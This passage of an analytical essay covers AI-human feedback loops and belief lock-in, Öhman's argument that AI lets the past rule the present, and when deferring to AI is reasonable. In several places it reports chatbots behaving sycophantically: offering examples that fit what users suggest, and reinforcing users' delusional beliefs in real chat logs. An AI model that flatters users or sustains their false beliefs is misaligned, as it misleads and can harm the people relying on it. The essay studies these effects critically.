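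In April 2026 the UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* announced that 27 police forces had received a map precise to 0.1 square kilometres, and that the hotspots would get more patrols, cameras and facial recognition. The risk of feedback depends on which offences go into the map. Police usually learn of a stabbing even if no officer is nearby, but they mostly find out that someone is carrying a knife by searching them. The College of Policing's *Knife crime prediction model* reports that the West Midlands force's own model is 38% more accurate than traditional hotspot mapping. If "accurate" means that the model matches later police records, district A's 60% forecast would also count as accurate.

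### How a belief can return as new evidence

A similar loop may exist between chatbots and their users. Someone tells a chatbot what they think, the company trains the next version on conversations like that one, and the new version repeats the idea to other people, who take it as independent confirmation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025), a follow-up to ProgressGym, presents a mathematical model of this process.

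The model has *N* participants, one AI and *N* − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round everyone takes a measurement, which is right on average but contains random error. Each user then combines their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI does the same with the estimates of all the users. A belief that seems to rest on more evidence gets more weight. If *p* is the evidence from someone's own measurements and *q* is the total evidence their belief seems to rest on, then

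*q*(user) = *p*(user) + λ₂ × *q*(AI)

*q*(AI) = *p*(AI) + λ₁ × (sum of *q* over all users)

where the *q* on the right is always from the previous round. λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how far each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means taking the other's evidence at face value, and 0.2 means counting it as a fifth of what it claims to be.

The mistake in this arithmetic is that *q*(AI) already contains the user's own earlier belief. Suppose every user has one unit of evidence. The AI counts λ₁ of a unit from each, or (*N* − 1)λ₁ in all, and each user then takes back λ₂ of that. One unit has returned as (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units, although nobody has measured anything new. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if this number is 1 or less, and that they settle on a false value if

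(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and one AI (*N* = 101) and trust of 0.05 on each side, each trip round the loop multiplies the evidence by 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25. Each unit returns as a quarter of a unit, then a sixteenth, and so on, which adds only a third to its proper weight. New measurements soon outweigh these repeats. With trust of 0.2 on each side, the multiplier is 4. After five trips, the first measurements count 1,024 times, while each new measurement counts once when it arrives. The group becomes ever more certain of a value it reached in the first few rounds, and later evidence can't change it.

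However, a belief can count as "false" here and still be nearly right. The 100 people's early measurements are right on average, so the group usually locks in a value close to the truth. In the second example, the typical final error is only about 6% of the typical error in a single measurement. The danger is much greater if the users all start with the same mistake. The model doesn't include this case, but it is the normal one with an inherited prejudice. New evidence would gradually correct the mistake below the threshold, but above it the group would keep most of the error and be very confident about it.

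### How realistic the assumptions are

The threshold for lock-in depends on how trust changes with the number of users. If the values of λ stay fixed, the threshold becomes implausibly low for a popular chatbot: with a million users, any trust above 0.001 on each side would be enough. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and that a poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averages its users' beliefs instead of adding them up, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1 for any number of users. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Some people do on some subjects, but this condition is much harder to meet than the one in the example.

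The model also assumes that users don't realise the AI has learned from them. If they did, they could subtract their own contribution. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests a version of this remedy on language models rather than people. These language models learned to give less weight to reports that came from an AI, then went through three rounds of AI reports and human repetitions of them, with no new evidence. The training reduced the drift in their beliefs and two measures of error by 65–77% in one family of models and 79–91% in another. But the remedy depends on knowing where a report came from, and a reader often can't tell whether a paragraph on a website originally came from a chatbot.

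A single user can make the same mistake even if the model is never retrained. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains that a chatbot that tends to agree will offer examples that fit whatever the user has suggested. If the user treats those examples as a fair sample, each one raises their confidence, even though the chatbot chose it because of what they said. This can happen even to a perfectly logical person who doesn't favor confirming evidence.

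Users in the model never talk to each other. Adding such contact to the model while leaving trust in the AI unchanged can only make lock-in easier, because it gives old beliefs another route back. Real friends and colleagues may have a different effect if they bring in information that the AI lacks, or if people listen to them instead of the AI. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites two recent studies that suggest this. In one, AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. The other found preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks.

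Independent fact-checking is also missing. Users keep taking measurements, but nobody compares the AI's estimate with the measurements alone. Another mathematical model, in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), suggests that outside evidence can restore a true belief if the evidence is strong enough to overcome the chatbot's agreement. Such evidence is easy to find for a date or a chemical property.

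Errors in moral values are harder to detect than factual errors, because no measurement can show that a whole society's values are wrong. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in which an assistant closely matches its user's values, so the user comes to trust it and use it more. The assistant's growing influence then holds the user to the preferences it learned earlier. Good personalisation causes this problem, and the user has little reason to complain.

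### One hundred simulated people and a million real conversations

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation that uses language instead of numbers. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, simulated 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. It also simulated an authority that these people believed was an expert, though it got its views by reading theirs. In each round, the authority summarised the group's opinions, and each person read the summary and revised their own. The four topics were a Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, whether public discussion has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring.

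On all four topics, diversity fell and the group moved close to one end of the scale. Opinions on Ginsburg began in two opposing camps, with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some final opinions were milder than their scores, such as the view that population decline benefits future generations "if well-managed". The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement without new evidence. It is weaker evidence about people, because one small model simulated everyone and followed instructions about how much to trust the authority.

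To study real users, the team used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models on a free website over about a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity is the size of the smallest branch that contains two concepts picked at random from what users wrote. If most pairs fit on a small branch, people are writing about similar things. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

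On these value-related concepts, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to Qiu and colleagues, a shift of specialised work from one model to the other wouldn't explain such a large difference on moral and political subjects. They suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people discover more uses for a chatbot.

They then checked whether diversity started to fall faster when the website switched to a new version of a model, as it should if new versions pass users' own ideas back to them. On the main measure, it did at all three switches they could study. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, though, the result depended on the measure, and one showed a change in the opposite direction that fell just short of statistical significance. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them. All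 six estimates pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

These results don't establish that users' beliefs passed into the chatbot and back to users. People often give a chatbot a task rather than an opinion, and someone who asks for help with a school essay on abortion may not reveal any view of it. A new version also differs from the old one in style and ability, which could change what people ask for even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence "early-stage" and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Research on recommendation systems, the closest older comparison, has produced conflicting findings about echo chambers.

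### Bias that passes from people to AI and back

Laboratory experiments can show more clearly whether an AI changes what people think. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the main one, in which 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" slightly too often. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers. New participants then judged each set, saw the model's judgement, and could change their answer. In a parallel experiment, other people took the place of the AI. The figures are the percentage of sets judged "more sad".

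| Stage | Passing through AI | Passing through people |
|---|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| AI or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New people, before seeing those judgements | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New people, while seeing those judgements | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The last two rows show people's first answers, before they saw the other judgement on that set. People working with the AI had therefore learned its bias, not just copied it. By the final block of trials, they chose "sad" 61.4% of the time. Those who worked with other people showed no significant change.

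The AI exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3% bias added, its own bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "sad" every time. The pictures didn't help it predict the random labels, and 53% of those labels were "sad", so "sad" was always the best guess. Language models can exaggerate the link between nurses and women in the same way.

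People's ideas about AI also affected how often they changed their answers. When participants saw a judgement that disagreed with theirs, they changed their answer 32.7% of the time if it came from an AI and 11.3% of the time if it came from another person. When it came from a person but the researchers said it came from an AI, they changed their answer 31.8% of the time.

AI influence can also be helpful. In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a longer follow-up. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both.

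The experiment most relevant to historical bias used Stable Diffusion, a popular program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed White men, although men of all races hold only about 44% of these jobs in the United States. The program had picked up this stereotype from old pictures. One hundred participants repeatedly chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. After seeing the program's pictures, they chose White men significantly more often than before, while abstract patterns had no such effect.

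None of these experiments tested the full loop, because the researchers did not train another AI on the second group's answers. They also measured effects only within a session, so the results don't show how long the bias lasts.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied real chat logs from people who showed delusional thinking. A statistical model in which the human and the chatbot influence each other fitted the conversations substantially better than one in which the human is the main source of the delusion. Over time, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier statements on its later ones, which suggests that a chatbot can sustain a false belief once it has expressed it.

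This is the most direct evidence so far that people and chatbots reinforce each other's false beliefs in ordinary use. But the researchers chose logs from people who already showed delusional thinking, so the study can't show how common the problem is. The loop also ran within conversations, so it could occur even if companies never trained on their users' chats. The loop in Qiu and colleagues' theory, by contrast, passes through the training of a new model.

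Such effects would not necessarily make a whole population think more alike, because a million people could each become more certain of a different belief. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) lists conditions that researchers could measure, including how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how much the models adapt to each user, and how often people act on the advice. Personalisation could preserve the differences between people's views while making it harder for each person to move away from their past views.

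Qiu and colleagues suggest two ways to get better evidence. AI companies could randomly vary what their chatbots do and follow users for longer, or outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some volunteers. Either method would let researchers compare similar people who differ only in what the AI told them, which the WildChat data doesn't allow.

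## The argument that AI gives the past power over the present

Carl Öhman, a political scientist at Uppsala University, argues that people who rely on AI let past generations rule the present one, and that this is wrong even when the system is fair and accurate. His objection differs from the concern about feedback loops, which do harm when they preserve or spread a mistake. If he is right, better data and better models would not address the main problem.

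### Öhman's argument in five steps

Öhman used the phrase "tyranny of the past" in a 2024 paper that compares language models with gods. The fullest version of the argument comes from Öhman (2025), in *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, and it amounts to five steps:

1. Data are traces of past events.
2. Training refines those traces into a system that can act, so what the system does is an extension of the past.
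3. When people rely on the system, past people therefore gain power over present ones.
4. Each generation should make its own decisions, however good its predecessors' decisions would have been.
5. So heavy reliance on AI is objectionable even if the system is unbiased and accurate.

The claim about data rests on a definition from the philosophy of information, in which a datum is a difference, such as that between a 0 and a 1. A difference must exist in a physical mark, which some event must have made. Even a false record fits this definition. A diary entry that gets yesterday's weather wrong is still a trace of someone writing it, though not of the weather.

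Öhman explains training by comparing data with oil. Tiny sea creatures die, sink and turn into crude oil, refineries turn the oil into petrol, and an engine turns the petrol into motion. He says there is no single moment when the organisms cease to exist. Developers likewise collect billions of posts, articles and records, clean them, and train a model on them until it can hold a conversation. He estimates that one person would need almost 100,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-4.

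In *AI isn't the future, it will trap us in the past*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Öhman makes the unusual moral claim that the danger would remain even if AI were "completely unbiased, fair, transparent" and clearly improved people's welfare and equality.

### Why he compares AI with gods

Öhman compares chatbots to gods to explain how past people could have power when none of them is giving orders. He uses an anthropologist's idea of a god as the authority of a whole group, including its dead, in the form of a single person. He doesn't think that chatbots are immortal or supernatural.

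The sociologist Émile Durkheim studied accounts of Aboriginal Australian groups that worshipped a plant or animal as a totem. Members felt that the totem had a power of its own, but Durkheim argued that they were feeling the power of their group, which they had projected onto it. Other early scholars thought that gods began as ancestors, whom later generations forgot as individuals and merged into one figure. Öhman thinks that training an AI does something similar, because it merges the words of many writers into one voice, which users then take for an independent being.

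These theories of religion are speculative, but the comparison can work as an illustration even if they are false. Its weakness is that a totem has power only because the group believes in it, while a program that finds tumours works whatever people believe. AI can still be like a totem in having authority, which people have to grant.

Öhman accepts that people grant this power willingly. In Uppsala University's *We buy a sense of security from machines*, he says that people are handing over control of their lives rather than losing it in the violent takeover they tend to imagine. His example is a young couple who have started to argue and ask an AI relationship coach whether to stay together. The coach has all their data and has learned from millions of similar couples. It gives a 98% probability of disaster, advises them to break up that day, and has already found each of them a better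 match. Öhman assumes that the coach is right, but thinks the couple would still lose something by obeying it, because people become who they are through courage and faith in one another.

### Judges and the chain novel

Öhman's most detailed example is the law, and he bases it on *Law's Empire* (1986) by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin compared judges to authors who take turns writing chapters of a novel. Each author has to continue the story without contradicting it. But the earlier chapters may be inconsistent, so each author also has to decide which parts matter most and what would make the whole book as good as possible. On this account, judges treat statutes and earlier rulings the same way.

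Suppose a statute from 1950 lets a dead tenant's "family" stay in the home, and for forty years courts have counted only spouses and blood relatives. An unmarried partner now asks to stay. The judge can't ignore the statute or the rulings, but still has to decide what "family" should mean in a society where many couples never marry. Öhman calls this a balance of power between generations, since living people decide how to read a law written by people who have died.

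Now suppose the judge relies on a model trained on the earlier rulings. In almost every similar case, a person who was neither a spouse nor a relative lost, so the model predicts that the partner will lose. If the judge adopts the prediction, the next model will have one more refusal in its training data. Past legislators wrote the statute, past judges set the precedents, and those precedents now also determine how the court reads both. In Öhman's phrase, the past is "tasked with interpreting itself". He adds that this would be bad even if the previous generation had been "flawless saints", because present judges ought to make the decisions.

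Öhman's worry applies mainly when a judge asks a model for a prediction. A language model could also write a good argument that an unmarried partner is family, since its training text includes decades of writing by and about unmarried couples. The judge would then have to decide whether the argument succeeds. But a judge who signed whatever the model drafted wouldn't be deciding anything either.

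Dworkin's theory may also support Öhman's argument less than Öhman supposes. Öhman acknowledges that people who want judges to follow the letter of the law, or the lawmakers' intentions, would welcome a machine that did so consistently. But Dworkin might have had to welcome a machine judge too. His ideal judge, Hercules, has superhuman intelligence and patience and finds the reading that makes the best moral sense of the law as a whole. A machine that reliably found that reading would seem to meet Dworkin's standard. To rule it out, Öhman needs a further reason why it matters who decides, and he takes one from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt.

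### Innovating and beginning

Arendt borrowed a parable from Franz Kafka about a person squeezed between two forces. As Öhman retells it, the past pushes the person forward with obligations, and the future pushes back, because people facing its problems look to the past for precedents and solutions. For most of history, tradition made this position bearable. Modern people no longer have a tradition with that authority, so they depend more on what Arendt called action, the capacity to begin.

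Producing something new isn't enough to count as beginning. In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt separated action from work, which makes the lasting things that people live among. According to Open Assembly, a website of the California Institute of the Arts, scientific inventions belong to the world of work. Action takes place between people when someone says or does something in public and others respond, and nobody can know beforehand where it will lead.

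The history of sexual harassment illustrates the difference between an innovation and a beginning in Arendt's sense. A very capable system might conceivably have detected a pattern in thousands of unexplained resignations and proposed a name for it, which would have been an innovation. But women would still have had to describe in public what had happened to them and demand that it stop. Their speaking out was a beginning because it committed them and changed what other people could do.

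This distinction lets Öhman accept AI's achievements. He expects AI to become genuinely innovative, and mentions its successes with protein structures and mathematical theorems. Berlin Review's *Whose Apocalypse?* (2026) refers to AI solving the hardest problems in mathematics. These results show that a system built from old text can do more than repeat it, since a proof that no mathematician had found was not in the training data. They are compatible with Öhman's argument because a proof is valid whoever finds it. But on his view, an answer to whether unmarried partners should count as family should bind a community only if its present members had a part in giving it.

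But the concession also weakens the connection between AI and the loss of beginning. If AI can produce ideas that its sources never contained, people can use those ideas to begin something. A campaigner who gets a slogan from a chatbot still has to defend it. People stop beginning things when they let an output decide for them, and they could do the same with advice from any adviser.

Öhman also needs to explain how much the ability to begin something new is worth. He writes that it is irrelevant whether AI would make more accurate legal decisions. A defendant who spent a year in prison because of a judge's independent mistake would disagree, and some new beginnings in politics have been disasters. Accuracy still matters, even if the freedom of present judges may justify accepting somewhat less accurate decisions on some questions.

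### Vallor's mirror and Wihbey's missing knowledge

The philosopher Shannon Vallor also connects AI with humanity's past in *The AI Mirror* (2024), but her main concern is that the past was flawed. As Öhman describes her view, AI is a mirror that gives a skewed reflection of the past and so reinforces inequalities among people alive today. Öhman replies that AI is the past itself in a reduced form. He compares this to hearing your mother on the phone, where the voice is hers and not just the phone's imitation of it.

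The two views support different objections to the hospital program that ranked patients by cost. On Vallor's view, the objection would be that it gave Black patients too little care, and predicting something better than cost would fix much of the problem. On Öhman's view, even a program that measured illness perfectly would be objectionable, because it would still use old records to determine who gets a nurse. Vallor's view is more convincing about identifying who is ill, since patients gain nothing from having someone judge that afresh. But how to weigh illness against cost is a question of values, and it does seem to matter that someone in the present considers it.

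The media scholar John Wihbey (2024) argues in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* that AI learns from the human past, while democracy often depends on knowledge and preferences that people have not yet expressed. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but have never put it into words. Wihbey calls this mismatch "epistemic anachronism". *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) includes the term in an overview of the risks of language models.

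Wihbey examines journalism, content moderation and polling. To see the problem with using AI for polling, suppose a council wants to turn a car park into a market and has a language model answer as the residents would. The model can draw on what similar people have written about parking and markets, but it can't take into account that the town's teenagers meet in the car park if nobody has written that down. It also can't report a preference that residents would form only after hearing a shopkeeper speak at a public meeting.

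The council could ask the residents and give the model their answers. This would often work, so Wihbey's problem is easier to reduce than Öhman's. But someone has to know what to ask, and a council that trusts the model has less reason to consult the residents. Wihbey calls for "epistemic modesty", or treating AI's judgements as incomplete. He also warns that public knowledge could increasingly be a by-product of earlier AI output, much as in the lock-in model.

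### Past events and past people

The claim that data are traces of the past is hard to deny, mainly because the definition is so broad. A thermometer reading from one second ago counts, and so does everything a human judge remembers. Öhman even includes the records of an electric meter, which give no past generation any power. Another of his examples is a program that finds tumours in X-rays, having learned from old images and from the doctors who labelled them. If the labels were correct, the program follows those doctors only in that it agrees with them about what a tumour looks like. People in the past gain power over a decision only when the data contain their judgements about what to do.

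A system also doesn't have to share the powers of the things it came from. Öhman says that a model consists of the past as a pancake consists of eggs, milk, flour and butter, but the hens that laid the eggs have no power over the person who eats the pancake. The phone call supports his argument better, because your mother decides what to say. Most people whose words end up in training data decided nothing about the cases in which a model now uses them. Someone who complained about a landlord online in 2012 wasn't trying to govern tenants in 2026. Earlier judges did mean to guide later ones, which is partly why law is his best example.

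Öhman concedes in a footnote that he has not yet explained how the past can logically extend into the present. He could avoid the difficulty by writing about influence instead of agency. People's attitudes can shape a later decision even if they never intended it, as the dialect experiments showed.

### What AI adds to books and statutes

The dead already influence the living through books, statutes and precedent. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues against thinking of large models mainly as intelligent agents and compares them with earlier information systems. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, groups them with writing, printing and sound recording. If none of those technologies created a tyranny of the past, it isn't obvious why AI would.

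Plato's King Thamus fears that writing will ruin people's memory. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, accepts that writing had a drawback but points out that it also made sustained argument across centuries possible. He thinks AI does harm only when people lose the ability to judge the work, change its direction and answer for it. He cites a 2026 trial as evidence that people can keep this ability. AI gave 70 clinicians a second opinion, and their diagnostic accuracy rose from 75% to 82% while they kept responsibility for the decision.

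Öhman replies that AI is far more interactive than earlier technologies. A judge using a law book from 1950 has to work out how it applies to a dispute that its author never imagined. In the chain novel, this is the part that belongs to the living, but a model can do it for the judge.

Readers can also tell from the date on an old book that its attitudes may be outdated, but a chatbot gives old judgements in today's language with no date attached. And nobody can find and repeal a norm that a model has learned the way a parliament can find and repeal an old statute.

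### Which past gains power

Öhman's essay warns of the dead reigning over the living, but many of the people who wrote the web text behind a chatbot are still alive. *TimeCapsule* (2026), which describes a model trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875, criticises ordinary models for leaning too far towards the present. When asked to write as Victorians, they use an old style but keep modern assumptions. If so, the strongest influence on a chatbot is our own generation as it was a few years ago. Öhman allows for this when he includes "our former selves" among the sources of data, but the influence of our recent selves is much milder than rule by the dead.

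People in the past also disagreed with one another, and even records made by the powerful can preserve other views. *From Archives to Algorithms* (Skarpelis, 2026) discusses the racial psychologist Ludwig Ferdinand Clauss, who faced expulsion from the Nazi party in the early 1940s for employing a Jewish woman, Margarete Landé. Clauss argued that Landé's experience of both Jewish and non-Jewish worlds gave her insights that "Aryan" researchers could not have. He meant to serve Nazi racial science, but as a result the party's own files contain an argument that undermines its claim that Jews were incapable of contributing to science.

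A historian can stop at a passage like that and ask what it means, but in training, many conventional passages outweigh it. *AI Literacy* (2026) argues that a model's answers reflect how authority is distributed in its training text, where formally published sources dominate marginal and oral ones. A user who asks a chatbot for dissenting views can often get them, but an ordinary question tends to return the view that people published most. This makes Öhman's "collective of ancestors" rather selective and brings his argument closer to Vallor's complaint about a partial reflection.

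### Choices that people make now

Developers today choose the data, the target and the post-training, and users choose the questions. When Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people, its engineers overrode the patterns it would have picked up from old photographs. In *The Means of Prediction*, which Berlin Review summarises, Maximilian Kasy argues that the real struggle over AI is between the people who control it and everyone else. *Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (2025) also compares AI with religious authority, using the Catholic Church's treatment of Galileo, but it places the power with today's companies, which decide which voices to amplify or mute.

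Öhman acknowledges the developers' labour and compares it with that of scientists who studied a stretch of the Amazon and reduced it to a diagram. He argues that the diagram is still a piece of the jungle. He also counts the human feedback used in post-training as data. But scientists choose what goes into a diagram, and a company that changes its chatbot's instructions is using power it holds now. Blaming the past can even hide such choices, as it did when Franglen defended the rules at St George's that he had written and could have changed.

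Stored knowledge can also give people more power over their own lives. Evgeny Morozov makes this case in a September 2026 essay in Flamman, *Så kan AI bli en kraft för frigörelse*. Like Öhman, he regards AI as humanity's collected knowledge, but he wants the public to take control of it. His example is Loren Cole, a cook who received a £60 parking charge in the English town of Ormskirk in July 2024. Cole used ChatGPT to contest it, beat the parking company in court and left with £462, including interest and fees. The legal knowledge that helped Cole defeat a present-day company came from other people, and most of it predated the dispute.

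### Systems that learn without old records

The argument does not apply well to systems that learn by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. Öhman accepts that it used no prior data and excludes it from his argument, along with rule-based systems and reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a system for actions that succeed.

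The exclusion matters more now because developers train language models partly by rewarding them for correct answers to mathematical and programming problems. These models start from human text, so the argument still covers part of what they learn. But a model attempting these problems may discover a method that nobody has used before.

Developers also use synthetic data generated by other models. Öhman asks whether such data are traces of the past and leaves the question for future work. By the same reasoning as for the diary entry, they are at least traces of a computer producing them, but that is not evidence about past people. Skarpelis argues that synthetic data lack an archive's tie to real people and events, so they are less likely to preserve the accidental clues that reveal other views. Training on them could therefore preserve the majority view of the past but lose more of the dissenting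 ones.

These cases also raise the question of how much Öhman's objection depends on the past. If every court adopted the verdicts of a machine judge trained only on simulated disputes, no earlier generation would be ruling through it, but present judges would still have stopped deciding. Similarly, the couple with the relationship coach would lose just as much by obeying an aunt who was always right. Carissa Véliz objects to prediction on similar grounds in her 2026 book *Prophecy*. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas, quotes her view that there is no democracy unless citizens have agency over their own lives.

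### The version of the argument that survives

A narrower version of Öhman's argument survives these objections. It applies when a question is about values, a system has learned from earlier people's answers to it, and the system's output settles the matter without anyone considering the question again. Old judgements then continue to govern people who had no say in them and can't argue with those who made them. Circumstances may also change in ways the old judgements don't allow for. Even if circumstances stay the same, nobody in the present has decided the question, so nobody can properly answer for the result.

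This could have happened at St George's without any prejudice. Even if Franglen's program had contained no penalties for women or people with non-European names, and the selectors whose grades he copied had been fair, from 1982 it would still have judged every applicant by the standards of the 1970s. New selectors might have come to put more weight on experience of caring for a sick relative, or less on hobbies. But with the program doing all the initial selection, they would have had little occasion to reconsider those standards.

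"Tyranny" is a strong word for a system that a medical school could switch off, but it fits better from the point of view of the applicants, who could neither switch it off nor learn its rules.

The narrower version doesn't apply to tumour detection, which is mostly a question of fact, or to Cole's parking charge, which a court still had to decide. It applies in the tenancy case if the judge treats the model's prediction as the answer, but not if the judge treats it as information about what earlier courts would have done. A legal duty to have a person review the output protects the tenant's partner only if the reviewer asks whether the earlier courts were right.

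## When it is reasonable to defer to an AI's judgement

Öhman's argument is strongest for questions about values. Someone who asks whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour mostly wants the right answer, so it would be odd for them to reject a better judgement than their own because it came from a program trained on old scans. Philosophers have long debated when people should take someone else's word on such questions, and several now apply that debate to AI.

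### What makes a source an authority

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, defines an authority in one sense as someone you believe is much better placed than you to know about a subject, and in another as someone who really is much better placed, whatever you believe. Jäger calls someone who meets both definitions a recognised authority. Bartsch, Neuberger and colleagues, in *Epistemic authority in the digital public sphere*, also require both, and they count technologies among the possible authorities. Many staff at St George's treated the admissions program as an authority, but nobody had tested whether it was good at picking future doctors.

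Authority depends on the subject, the time and the person asking. If an adviser is right 80% of the time and you are right 78% of the time, Jäger wouldn't normally call the adviser your authority, because the gap is too small. A doctor whose advice has been sound for years should lose that status when she tells you to take 4,000 pills. An authority doesn't have to be an expert, so a grandmother who doesn't know much about fish can still be her grandchild's authority on how they breathe. An expert who can't explain anything to outsiders may be no use to them as an authority, so Jäger offers a further definition that also requires an authority to be able and willing to help you find out what you want to know.

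### Whether an AI can be an authority

Most definitions of authority were written with people in mind and assume that an authority has beliefs and intends to communicate them. Present AI systems probably do neither. In 2025 the philosopher Rico Hauswald considered denying that AI can be an authority, granting that it has beliefs, or changing the definition, and chose the last. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) quotes his account, on which deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to justify believing what they suggest.

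Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is too broad. The rings of a tree are a reliable sign of its age, but nobody would call a tree an authority on how old it is. Hauswald could reply that a chatbot answers follow-up questions and adapts to what the user wants to know, which a tree can't do. That would bring his account closer to Jäger's requirement that an authority be able to help.

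*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that AI lacks the understanding that expertise requires, but that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own work can form a hybrid with it that is both an expert and an authority. According to a summary of the paper by the University of Zurich's bioethics institute (IBME, *New Publication*), AI on its own can have only "weak authority in certain contexts".

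Recent results make it harder to say how much the missing understanding matters. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and the best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 98% of the final answers right. A physicist who needs one of those answers loses little if the AI doesn't understand it. But *TheoPhysEval* also points out that physicists have to decide which questions to ask and how to turn them into calculations, and that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in the field. Someone who wants an explanation, or who faces a situation unlike those the AI was tested on, has more reason to care whether the AI understands.

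Mizrahi also objects that language models are "bullshit machines", drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of "bullshit" for talk produced without regard to whether it is true. He adds that an authority must be able to take responsibility for what it says, and a language model can't. The first objection seems a weak reason to disbelieve an output, since a source with no concern for truth can still be right nearly always, and we can measure how often it is. The second is more serious, because a doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful, and her patient has someone to complain to. A language model's lack of accountability doesn't make its diagnosis any less likely to be correct, but it is a good reason to want a person or a company to answer for the output, especially when it is a judgement about a person.

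Some of this dispute is about words. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, say that people who compare AI with experts meant only to show that it could be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. Bell adds that even a perfect definition wouldn't tell a layperson which of two AI systems to believe. Bell suggests judging the systems as we would human advisers, by how often they have been right, whether others agree with them, and what biases they have.

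### The track-record argument

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that when a source qualifies as an authority, its belief "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing *p*", where *p* is the claim in question. This is called preemption. You don't have to forget your own reasons, but you stop using them to decide what to believe.

The main argument for preemption, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is based on the authority's track record. If a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own view will tend to lower your accuracy. This would apply, for example, if an AI got 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, you got 70 right, and its mistakes were unrelated to yours.

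| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 63 | 7 |
| You wrong | 27 | 3 |

You and the AI disagree on 34 questions, of which you get seven right and the AI gets 27. You both get another 63 right, so if you always follow the AI, you get 90 right. If you toss a coin whenever you disagree, you get 80 on average (63 + 17). Overruling the AI helps only if you are right in more than half of the cases in which you overrule it.

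However, your own view is still useful evidence. When you and the AI agree, the shared answer is right in 63 of 66 cases, or about 95%. When you disagree, the AI is right in 27 of 34, or about 79%. Someone who replaced their own reasons entirely with the AI's judgement would be 90% confident every time and wouldn't know which patients to send for a second test. Jäger describes a similar argument by Katherine Dormandy, that two independent reasons support a belief better than one. Defenders of preemption reply that this can count the same evidence twice, because the authority may already have considered your reasons. Double counting would be a problem if you and the AI had both relied on the same blurred scan, since you would tend to make the same mistakes.

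You may also have information that the AI lacks, such as that the patient has stopped taking her tablets. Suppose this happens in eight of the disagreements, and you are right in six of those eight. If you overrule the AI only in those cases, you lose two correct answers and gain six, for a total of 94. The track-record argument is therefore a sound objection to overruling an authority at random or out of pride, but it doesn't show that you should never overrule one.

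### Lange's objections and his alternative

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems could be authorities, but argues that the familiar problems with preemption get worse when the authority is an AI.

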